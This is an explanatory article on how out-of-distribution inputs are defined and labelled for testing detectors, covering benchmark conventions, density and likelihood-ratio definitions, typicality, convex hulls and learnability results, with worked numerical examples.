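# Defining ground truth for out-of-distribution inputs, and using model behaviour to label them

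## What an out-of-distribution detector does and where its test labels come from

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from examples but will give an answer for any input, including one that fits none of its categories. A detector is an extra check, often a short calculation on the classifier's output or inner workings, that flags out-of-distribution inputs. What happens after a flag depends on the application. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, describe a food classifier that should reject selfies, and a self-driving car that should raise a warning and hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and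 Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, worried about a medical model that gives confident diagnoses in difficult cases that it should pass to a person.

Testing a detector requires a set of inputs, each correctly labelled as foreign or not. These labels are harder to supply than one might expect.

A classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs can output only "cat" or "dog". Suppose it receives an image of an aeroplane, a badly blurred photograph of a cat, an image of a wolf and a drawing of a dog. Which of the four are out-of-distribution?

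The aeroplane is the easy case because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and adds that the classifier may still be confident if the aeroplane happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs.

Papers disagree about whether an image like the blurred cat is out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a large public benchmark for detectors, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise it as one. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice in a similar case. It counts a photograph of a skin lesion as out-of-distribution if it has ink marks on it and the training photographs had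 none, although ink does not make a benign lesion malignant.

Two software projects disagree about whether a drawing of a familiar object is out-of-distribution. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the version usually used to train classifiers has 1,000 categories. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions of things from those categories. Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, in *PyTorch-OOD*, treat ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution, reasoning that it differs so much from ordinary ImageNet photographs that models misclassify most of it. Zhang and colleagues treat the same images as in-distribution. They object that detectors score better on the PyTorch-OOD test by flagging pictures that a human annotator would never call unknown.

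A wolf is not a dog, so it looks like a new category, but this depends on what "dog" means to a classifier trained only to tell dogs from cats. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined". They discuss a classifier for dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. One could equally call it a classifier for animals and vehicles, which would make the cat merely an unusual animal. By the same reasoning, the wolf is either a new category or an odd-looking member of the dog family.

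### The terms

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, modelled as a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and class labels y. A class label is the category of the thing shown, such as "cat". Researchers have only a finite sample from this distribution. They call an input in-distribution (ID) if they treat it as coming from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they treat it as coming from another source. This is a judgment by the researchers, because no measurement on a single input can settle which source it came from.

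Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of difference between sources. Semantic shift changes what the input shows, so that the correct class is not among those the model was trained to recognise, as with the aeroplane. Covariate shift changes the input's appearance or style but not its correct class, as with the blurred cat and the drawing. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, stays the same.

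Most of the field uses "OOD" only for semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a classifier should be able to cope with covariate-shifted inputs, so a detector should not reject them. The survey by Yang and colleagues accepts this as the mainstream view but allows exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, an operator may want a model to refuse any input that isn't exactly like its training data. Much of the disagreement over the drawing is therefore about what the classifier is for.

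The in/out label is the reference answer, ID or OOD, used to score a detector in a test. It is separate from the class label. Everybody agrees that the drawing's class label is "dog", but its in/out label is disputed.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a detector score S(x) for each input and flags the input as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Low confidence suggests an OOD input, so the score can be 1 minus the confidence. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so this score lies between 0 and 0.5.

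The threshold is a practical choice, since a lower one catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because when OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen OOD input a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

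Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier receives the four disputed images and two ordinary photographs, and a confidence-based detector produces the scores below. The scores are invented, but the low score for the wolf is plausible, since a classifier trained only on cats and dogs could well give a wolf a probability close to 1 of being a dog.

| Image | Detector score | In/out label if only a new category counts as OOD | In/out label if any departure from ordinary cat and dog photographs counts as OOD |
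|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.02 | ID | ID |
| Wolf | 0.05 | OOD | OOD |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.10 | ID | ID |
| Drawing of a dog | 0.30 | ID | OOD |
| Aeroplane | 0.35 | OOD | OOD |
| Blurred cat | 0.40 | ID | OOD |

If only new categories are labelled OOD, there are two OOD images and four ID images, which makes eight pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The wolf, at 0.05, scores higher than only the photograph of the dog. The aeroplane, at 0.35, scores higher than both photographs and the drawing but lower than the blurred cat. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in four of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the detector looks no better than chance.

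With the labels in the last column, there are four OOD images and two ID images, which again makes eight pairs. The wolf still outscores one of the ID photographs, and the drawing, the aeroplane and the blurred cat each outscore both. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, or 0.875, which is a respectable result. The classifier, the detector and all six scores are the same as before, and only the labels for the drawing and the blurred cat have changed.

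Many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, treats ID images as the positives. It sets the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, then measures the share of OOD images that also pass. ODIN cut that share from 34.7% to 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD images as the positives, so the threshold has to catch 95% of OOD images, and the false positives are ID images wrongly flagged. The AUROC is the same under either convention once the sign of the score is flipped to match, but FPR@95 generally differs, so two papers that report it may be reporting different quantities.

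### The label as a record of where the file came from

All of these measures need in/out labels, and since 2016 the usual way to get them has been to reuse whole datasets. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets to make evaluation easier. The survey adds that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often had only low-quality or proprietary test data.

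To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on the training part of dataset A. They label A's held-out test part ID and everything in another dataset, B, OOD, then measure how well the detector score separates the two. In one experiment, A was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, and B was SUN, a collection of images of 397 kinds of scene. Using the classifier's confidence alone as the score gave an AUROC of 0.95. With the handwritten digits of MNIST as A and the printed characters of notMNIST as B, the AUROC was 0.85, even though the classifier's average confidence on the printed characters was 92%. Detection can work in such a case because confidence on real digits tends to be even higher.

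The same paper applied the recipe to text and speech, where "another dataset" meant several different things. For a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, Hendrycks and Gimpel used product reviews and snippets by professional film critics as OOD data, although both classes still apply to those texts. For a speech recogniser, they mixed recordings from the original dataset with noise from airports, trains and restaurants, and called the result OOD although a human listener could still hear the speakers clearly. For a model that sorts newsgroup posts by subject, they held out five of the twenty subjects in a single dataset. The AUROC was 0.94 or more for the reviews, at least 0.98 for the noisy speech and 0.75 for the held-out subjects. The first two results concern covariate shift and the last concerns semantic shift, so the scores do not all measure the same ability.

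Later benchmarks kept this method but applied it more strictly. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the common practice as treating a whole dataset as ID and several others that share no category with it as OOD. They removed images whose categories overlapped, including 1,207 from one OOD dataset and 1,305 from another for the CIFAR-10 test, although such cleaning does not catch every wrongly labelled image.

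The in/out label is mostly a record of which dataset a file came from. PyTorch-OOD's *General Information* page sets the convention that ID samples have class labels of zero or above and OOD samples have negative ones. The loading code in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood* assigns −1 by default to every image in three OOD datasets, including one of nature photographs and one of scenes, without examining what each image shows.

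Labels of this kind are easy to produce and reproduce, and they do not depend on the model under test. But two datasets usually differ in camera, resolution, background and framing as well as in subject, and a detector that responds to any of these differences will score well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a score built from the statistics of a network's early layers, and meant to pick up only covariate shift, beat every earlier method on the classic MNIST benchmark and came close to perfect. A near-perfect AUROC on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a detector can recognise a new category.

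Sometimes the two datasets come from nearly the same source. CIFAR-100 is a standard OOD set for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, yet Zhang and colleagues point out that both are subsets of a larger collection called Tiny Images. They chose the pair because this keeps differences of style small. Here "out" means a different list of categories, while for MNIST and a set of street scenes it also means a different kind of picture. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets.

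### Detectors and labelling rules

In/out labels can come from an input's dataset of origin or from the model's behaviour on that input. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a line of work they call failure detection, in which an image is ID if the classifier gets it right and OOD if it gets it wrong. The label then depends on both the image and the model, so retraining the model may change it. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier treated errors and out-of-distribution inputs as two separate problems, using confidence to predict whether the classifier had made an error and, separately, whether an input came from another distribution.

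A signal taken from a model can be used as a detector or as a labelling rule. A detector predicts an in/out label that somebody has fixed by other means, so its prediction can be wrong. A labelling rule defines the in/out label, so there is no separate label it could fail to match. Confidence can be used either way, and so can the distance between an input's features (the numbers that represent it in an inner layer of the network) and those of the training data.

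Suppose the same score is used both to label the six images and to detect the OOD ones, with an image defined as OOD whenever its score is above 0.2. The drawing, the aeroplane and the blurred cat become OOD, and the other three become ID. The OOD image now has the higher score in all nine OOD–ID pairs, so the AUROC is exactly 1. This definition guarantees a perfect result without improving the detector. It also makes the wolf ID, even though the classifier mistakes it for a dog.

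Li and colleagues base their case against current detectors on this same distinction. They argue that confidence indicates whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature distance indicates whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs as OOD inputs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and a standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. This counts as a failure because the in/out labels came from the categories. If the labels had also come from feature distance, most of the dogs would have been labelled in-distribution and the results would not have shown the failure.

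For a deployed system, the choice of label decides which behaviour counts as a mistake. With the threshold for the six images at 0.2, the detector stops the drawing, the aeroplane and the blurred cat, and lets the wolf through. If the system sorts pet pictures for the public, two of those three refusals are false alarms, and each rejects an image that the classifier might have labelled correctly. If it is closer to the skin-lesion system, where unfamiliar marks on the image make the classifier less accurate, the operator wants all three refusals, and a person should look at those images. In both settings, the detector does not flag the wolf, and the classifier labels it a dog.

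## Why a single input has no true in-or-out label

Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" means that an input came from a distribution other than the one behind the training data. A distribution describes how often a process generates each possible input, so the label depends on which process generated the input. When two processes can generate the same input, the input alone does not show which one did.

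Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier was trained on photographs from an animal shelter and later also receives photographs from a wildlife camera. The camera mostly captures wolves and deer, but occasionally a pet dog. By the literal definition, the photograph of that dog is OOD, while an identical photograph from the shelter would be ID. Someone who knows where each file came from can label both correctly, but a detector receives only the pixels, so it can't distinguish them.

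### What the answer depends on

The pixels can still support a probability. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs at x, meaning the probability per unit of length or volume around x. Let q(x) be the density of OOD inputs, and let π be the share of all incoming inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule then gives

P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

The numerator measures how often OOD inputs like x arrive, and the denominator measures how often such inputs arrive from either source.

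If inputs are single numbers and ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then p(x) is about 0.054 at x = 2. If OOD inputs follow N(3, 1), q(x) is about 0.242 at the same point, roughly 4.5 times p(x). With π = 0.5, the probability that this input is OOD is about 82%. With π = 0.01, it is only about 4%, because there are 99 ID inputs for every OOD one, and enough of them land near 2 to outnumber the OOD inputs there. If OOD inputs follow N(−3, 1) instead, the probability is only about 1 in 36,000, even with π = 0.5.

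The three cases have the same input and training distribution. They differ only in q and π, which nobody knows in advance. For the cat-or-dog classifier, q would have to cover every new animal, camera fault and prank it will ever be given, and π would depend on who uses the classifier. If a language model's training corpus is undisclosed, outsiders do not know p either.

Even someone who knew p, q and π could not always tell which source an input came from. With q = N(3, 1) and π = 0.5, the best possible rule flags everything above 1.5. It misclassifies 6.7% of the inputs from each source, and no detector can exceed an AUROC of about 0.98. Certainty is possible only where p(x) or q(x) is exactly zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the pixels makes the density non-zero everywhere. With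 such noise, even photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers do not meet this condition.

### Low density as the definition

One way to define OOD without q is to call an input OOD if p(x) is below some threshold. Researchers can estimate p with a generative model, which learns to produce examples like its training data. Many generative models can also compute a density for any input. Some researchers in materials science use a simpler kernel density estimate to measure distance from the training data.

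A typical threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, so the other 5% are out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition. For N(0, 1), a density threshold accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. But the region below 1.64 also holds 95% of the inputs, so an input of 1.8 is ID under the first choice and OOD under the second. Le Lan and Dinh note that infinitely many regions hold 95% of the inputs. Those who prefer the high-density region usually do so because they expect OOD inputs to fall where the density is low.

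Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a small example in which OOD inputs have higher log density on average than ID inputs. ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(0, ε²) with ε small, so the OOD inputs cluster near the mean. If p is the exact ID density, the average of log p(x) is −½ log 2π − ½ for ID inputs and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for OOD inputs. With ε = 0.1, these are −1.42 and −0.92. A detector that flags low density would have an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing.

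Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a test for outliers, which are unusual values under p. They object to using it to test whether an input came from another distribution, since that distribution may produce values that are ordinary under p.

*Resultant* (2024) cites a general account of the problem, in which the average log density, log p(x), over OOD inputs drawn from q equals −KL(q‖p) − H(q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), grows as q moves away from p, which lowers the average. The entropy of q, H(q), is low when OOD inputs vary little, which raises the average. In the example with ε = 0.1, moving from p to q lowers the average by 1.81 through the divergence and raises it by 2.30 through the entropy. *Resultant* still describes the failure of likelihood, the density that a model gives to an input, as unresolved in deep generative models.

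The same thing happens with images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed densities for held-out CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN scored 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image is made up of 3,072 numbers, or dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN.

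Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. So did Glow when the researchers trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, although a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods. Their explanation, which matches the small example, is that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean but SVHN varies less, so its images sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution.

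This is possible even though the CIFAR-10 model never saw a house number, because in high dimensions a region of high density can contain almost no samples. For example, a standard normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates has its highest density at the centre, but almost every sample lies within about 2 units of a sphere of radius √3072, or roughly 55. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density on that sphere, yet samples almost never fall near the centre because the volume there is so small.

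### The same input in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect density model would have the same problem, because an input's density depends on how we represent the input.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere, and another file format stores y = x² instead. No information is lost, since x = √y. But squaring squeezes the small values together and spreads the large ones apart, which changes the density. The density of y equals the density of x divided by the slope |dy/dx|, so here it is 1/(2x). Storing y = √x would have the opposite effect.

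| Input | Density if the file stores x | Density if the file stores x² | Density if the file stores √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |
| x = 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

With a threshold of 0.6, neither input is OOD in the first or third format, but the larger one is OOD in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the smaller one OOD in the third format. The labels change even though the process that generated the inputs stays the same.

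Le Lan and Dinh argue that an in/out label should survive any reversible change in how an input is represented, because the label concerns the object in the picture and not the file format. They prove that density can fail this requirement. Under mild conditions, some choice of coordinates gives every input the same density, and other choices can produce almost any ranking of inputs. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of any two inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

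Pixel values depend on the sensor, the camera's processing and how someone resized the image, and people don't make these choices with OOD detection in mind. Le Lan and Dinh built an image of 15,625 pixels in which most are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is dark grey, slightly lighter than the near-black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but by density the white and near-black pixels are equally normal, and only the barely visible dark grey ones are anomalous.

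One could reasonably object that digital images take a finite number of values, so each image has a probability and not just a density, and relabelling the values doesn't change the probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but the probabilities then depend on how finely one divides the inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many cats as dogs. A model that tracks breeds gives each cat breed a probability of 1 in 20 and each dog breed 1 in 2,000, so by that measure every dog is 100 times more OOD than every cat. A model that tracks only "cat" and "dog" gives both the same probability. Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user wants to count as OOD.

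### Likelihood ratios and the choice of q

The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) compares how readily the two sources produce x. Unlike p(x) alone, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. For any fixed π, P(OOD | x) rises with the ratio, so the ratio ranks inputs correctly even when π is unknown. The value of π affects only where to put the threshold.

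By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test misses fewer OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than one that thresholds the ratio of the OOD density q to the ID density. When ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(0, 0.01), this test flags inputs close to zero and has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.06 for flagging inputs with low ID density. The ID density peaks at x = 0, but q is ten times higher there, so an input at that point has a 91% probability of being OOD if half of all inputs are OOD (π = 0.5).

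Li and colleagues use a similar case to show that a better model of p can make a worse detector. ID inputs follow N(0, 1), OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), and the detector flags inputs with low density under a model N(μ, 1). With the exact model, μ = 0, the detector flags large negative inputs as well as large positive ones, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left makes the model a very poor description of the ID data. But its density then falls as x rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, and the AUROC approaches 0.92. They saw the same conflict in the features of a network trained on ImageNet, where OOD detection steadily improved as they deliberately degraded a density model of the features.

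Zhang and Wischik therefore regard the likelihood ratio as the principled method, whereas other researchers had presented it as a fix for density. Using it requires choosing q, the distribution of OOD inputs. Zhang and Wischik point out that the low-density rule also involves a choice of q, since it is the same as a likelihood ratio with a constant q. A constant q means that OOD inputs are spread evenly, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinates.

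Other methods use a more deliberate stand-in for q:

- Some fit q to a large collection of miscellaneous images.
- Others fit it to training images after scrambling their content, in the hope that only the background statistics survive.
- Another method uses the size of the image after compression, and halves q for every extra bit. This makes simple images such as house numbers likely under q and cancels much of their advantage under p.

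Zhang and Wischik show that even a detector based on the uncertainty in a classifier's output is equivalent to a likelihood ratio for some distribution q, though they know of no work on what q looks like.

Each stand-in is a guess about the OOD inputs and can be wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on perturbed images fail for certain OOD datasets. Zhang and Wischik review work in which collections of real images do better than altered training images, and they suspect this is because the real images resemble the OOD test sets or overlap with them. If so, the good results partly reflect how well the researchers guessed the test sets. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

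### Typical sets and groups of inputs

Typicality is another attempt to identify out-of-distribution inputs without using q. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low. The typical set of p contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is within some tolerance of its average, which is the entropy of p. For the normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates, this set is the thin shell, which excludes the centre even though the density is highest there.

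Their test averages −log p(x) over a group of M inputs and measures the distance between that average and the average for the training data. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many groups of size M from held-out ID data and record the same distance for each. The test then flags any group whose distance is larger than 99% of the recorded distances.

Several inputs known to share a source give more evidence about that source than one input does. With N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) as before, a single input at 2 favours the OOD source by a factor of 4.5. If ten inputs known to share a source average 2, together they favour the OOD source by a factor of about 3.3 million, which leaves almost no doubt even with π = 0.01.

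For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of SVHN groups of two images and all groups of 10, with about 1% false alarms. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups, even with 150 images per group. With a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images were closer to the training average than held-out faces were, so no tolerance could have separated the two.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several tests as groups got much larger. They used five datasets of tabular records, treating one class as ID and each other class as OOD. The models were probabilistic circuits, which allow exact calculation of probabilities. Their own test, hierarchical likelihood distance (HLD), compares average likelihoods at many points inside the model instead of only at its output. They set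 every test to raise false alarms on 5% of groups.

| Group size | OOD groups flagged by typicality | Real ID groups flagged by typicality | OOD groups flagged by HLD | Real ID groups flagged by HLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 4.8% | 71.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 9.1% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.1% | 75.3% | 100% | 17.8% |

HLD flagged single OOD records hardly more often than ID ones, but it was nearly perfect on groups of 100. However, false alarms on real ID data also rose with group size, and typicality eventually flagged three-quarters of ID groups. This happens because the tests compare a group with the trained model's distribution, which never exactly matches that of the real data, and a large enough group reveals the difference. On full-size images of handwritten digits, which are harder to model, HLD flagged 82% of ID groups of 1,000.

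A test result for a group also does not label its members. These tests assume that the whole group came from one source. If a few OOD inputs are mixed with many ordinary ones, flagging the group does not show which inputs are OOD.

Typicality also depends on which summary of the input is used. Li and colleagues ask why a point in the normal distribution should be judged by its distance from the centre rather than by another summary, such as the average of its coordinates. The centre is atypical by distance but typical by average, since its average is exactly 0. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is typical by distance, since it is exactly √3072 from the centre, but its average of 1 is atypical because random samples have averages within a few hundredths of 0. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, because the typical set is defined through the density, and every input is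 typical in coordinates that make the density uniform.

### Outside the convex hull

A geometric definition uses no probabilities, so it needs no q, π or threshold. The convex hull of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. An input is ID if it lies inside the hull and OOD if it lies outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) justifies this test on the grounds that a model can probably interpolate between known examples inside the hull but has to extrapolate outside it.

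Defining in-distribution inputs as those inside the convex hull of the training data fails because ordinary test data almost never lie inside it. The clearest case is when there are at least as many dimensions as training points. For example, the hull of two points on a sheet of paper is a line segment, and a third point placed at random will almost surely miss it.

Adding training data is a very slow way to bring new inputs inside the convex hull of the training set. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, that is about 10⁴⁵⁹ points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

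Using a network's features instead of pixels does not solve this problem, even though features are fewer and better organised. Balestriero and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, which represents each image by 512 features, and kept a random selection of them. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. By this definition, nearly the whole ImageNet test set is OOD, although researchers use it to measure ordinary accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull does not indicate that a model will perform badly.

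The hull also contains inputs that should count as out-of-distribution. The pixel-by-pixel average of every cat and dog photograph in the training set is inside the hull by definition, but it is a featureless blur that no camera at the shelter would produce.

Distance from the hull may still be informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images all lie outside the hull, but are much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels are to the hull of shuffled training images. But labelling inputs by distance means choosing a distance measure and a threshold, so the definition loses the simplicity that made it appealing.

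### What ID data alone can teach a detector

Density, typicality and the hull are particular ways of drawing a boundary from ID data. Learning theorists study whether any method at all could do this, usually in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework. A learner sees samples from p but none from q, and must produce a rule for flagging inputs. The rule's error is (1 − π) times the share of ID inputs it flags, plus π times the share of OOD inputs it misses. Detection is learnable if, for every pair of p and q under consideration, the learner can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error, with probability as high as desired.

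In the example with single numbers, suppose p is N(0, 1), π is 0.5, and q is either N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1). The best rule flags everything above 1.5 in the first case and everything below −1.5 in the second, with an error of 6.7% in each. But the training data look the same in both cases, so the learner has to use one rule for both, and any such rule has an error of at least 9.3% in at least one of them. More training data would not lower this minimum, because the data contain no information about q.

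Fang, Li and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They showed that perfect detection is impossible when p and q overlap, and that detection can be unlearnable even when p and q never produce the same input, at least if the learner chooses from a set of rules of limited complexity. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) adds that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in several practical settings.

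*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result for non-overlapping distributions by removing the limit on complexity. Part of the argument uses rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A learner that sees only accepted numbers can never work out which number is missing. Across all non-overlapping pairs, no learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. The result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and contains a perfect rule.

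Garov and Chaudhuri get their positive results by relaxing what "learnable" means. In uniform learning, one fixed number of training inputs must be enough for every pair of p and q. In non-uniform learning, the number can vary from pair to pair, as long as the learner eventually stops by itself with a good rule. They worked out which assumptions are enough for each.

| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
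|---|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | Not in general | Not in general |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The regions are separate, and the density of either ID or OOD inputs changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The regions are separate and the ID region is convex | Not in general, with two or more dimensions | Not in general, with two or more dimensions |
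| The regions are separate, the ID region is convex, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | Not in general, even if the ID region has a known maximum width |

If the ID and OOD regions are at least τ apart, a detector can accept every input less than τ from some training input. It never accepts an OOD input, because none is that close to an ID input, and it covers more of the ID region as the training data grows. If densities change gradually, little OOD probability can lie right next to the ID region, so a similar method with a smaller radius works.

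For convex regions, the method accepts only points in the convex hull of the training data. The ID region must contain this hull, so the method never accepts an OOD input. If the ID distribution has no density, its inputs might lie almost entirely on the edge of a circle, where the hull of any finite sample misses nearly all of them. A density ensures that the hull eventually fills the region, but this can require a very large training set. For example, points spread uniformly through a ball have a density, but in 3,072 dimensions the hull would reject nearly all new ID points until the training set approached 10⁴⁵⁹ examples.

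Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort. A gap between the regions is plausible when a benchmark pairs photographs of animals with photographs of house numbers, but much less so for the blurred cat, because a sharp photograph can be blurred gradually, with no gap along the way.

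## Labelling by category and by kind of change

Most benchmarks for OOD detection label inputs by category. An input is ID if its correct class is among the classes the model can output, and OOD otherwise. Under this new-class rule, the aeroplane given to the cat-or-dog classifier is OOD, while the blurred cat and the drawing of a dog are ID.

The rule avoids several problems with density. A photograph shows the same thing in any file format, so the label does not depend on coordinates. Nobody has to estimate p or guess q, and retraining the classifier changes no labels as long as its list of classes stays the same. The rule is also useful in practice, since flagging an aeroplane always prevents an error by a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog".

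In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected to treating any dataset other than the training set as OOD and argued that the distinction should be semantic "for a specified context". The context matters because the correct class depends on the task. For example, researchers often use Textures, a collection of surface patterns, as OOD data for ImageNet classifiers, but many images in its "striped" class show zebras. "Striped" is not an ImageNet class, but "zebra" is, so these images are ID for an object classifier.

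### Class names that overlap

Comparing two lists of class names works only if the names either mean the same thing or exclude each other. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where they do neither. "African bush elephant" and "African elephant" are different names for what may be the same animal, and "corn" is a kind of "food". If a classifier with a "food" class labels a picture of corn "food", it is right, so flagging the picture as out-of-distribution prevents no error.

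ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 21,000 classes, including the usual 1,000 (ImageNet-1K). One way to find OOD images is to take the remaining classes and drop any that lie above or below an ID class in the tree. This removes "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream", but it misses other overlaps. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, point out that "herbivore" is neither above nor below "cattle" in the tree, although cattle are herbivores. "Viola" and "violin" are separate classes that people can hardly tell apart without seeing the two instruments side by side, and nearly every picture of an "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is an ID class.

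Labelling subspecies and close relatives requires deciding how literally to read a class name. The ImageNet class for orangutans lists several synonyms, including "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) does not count it as OOD, because many ImageNet photographs fit only some of the names of their class. The paper does count the northern elephant seal as OOD, because it differs from the ID class "sea lion" in several ways, such as having no visible ears. Both decisions are reasonable, but they rest on zoology that a classifier's user may not care about.

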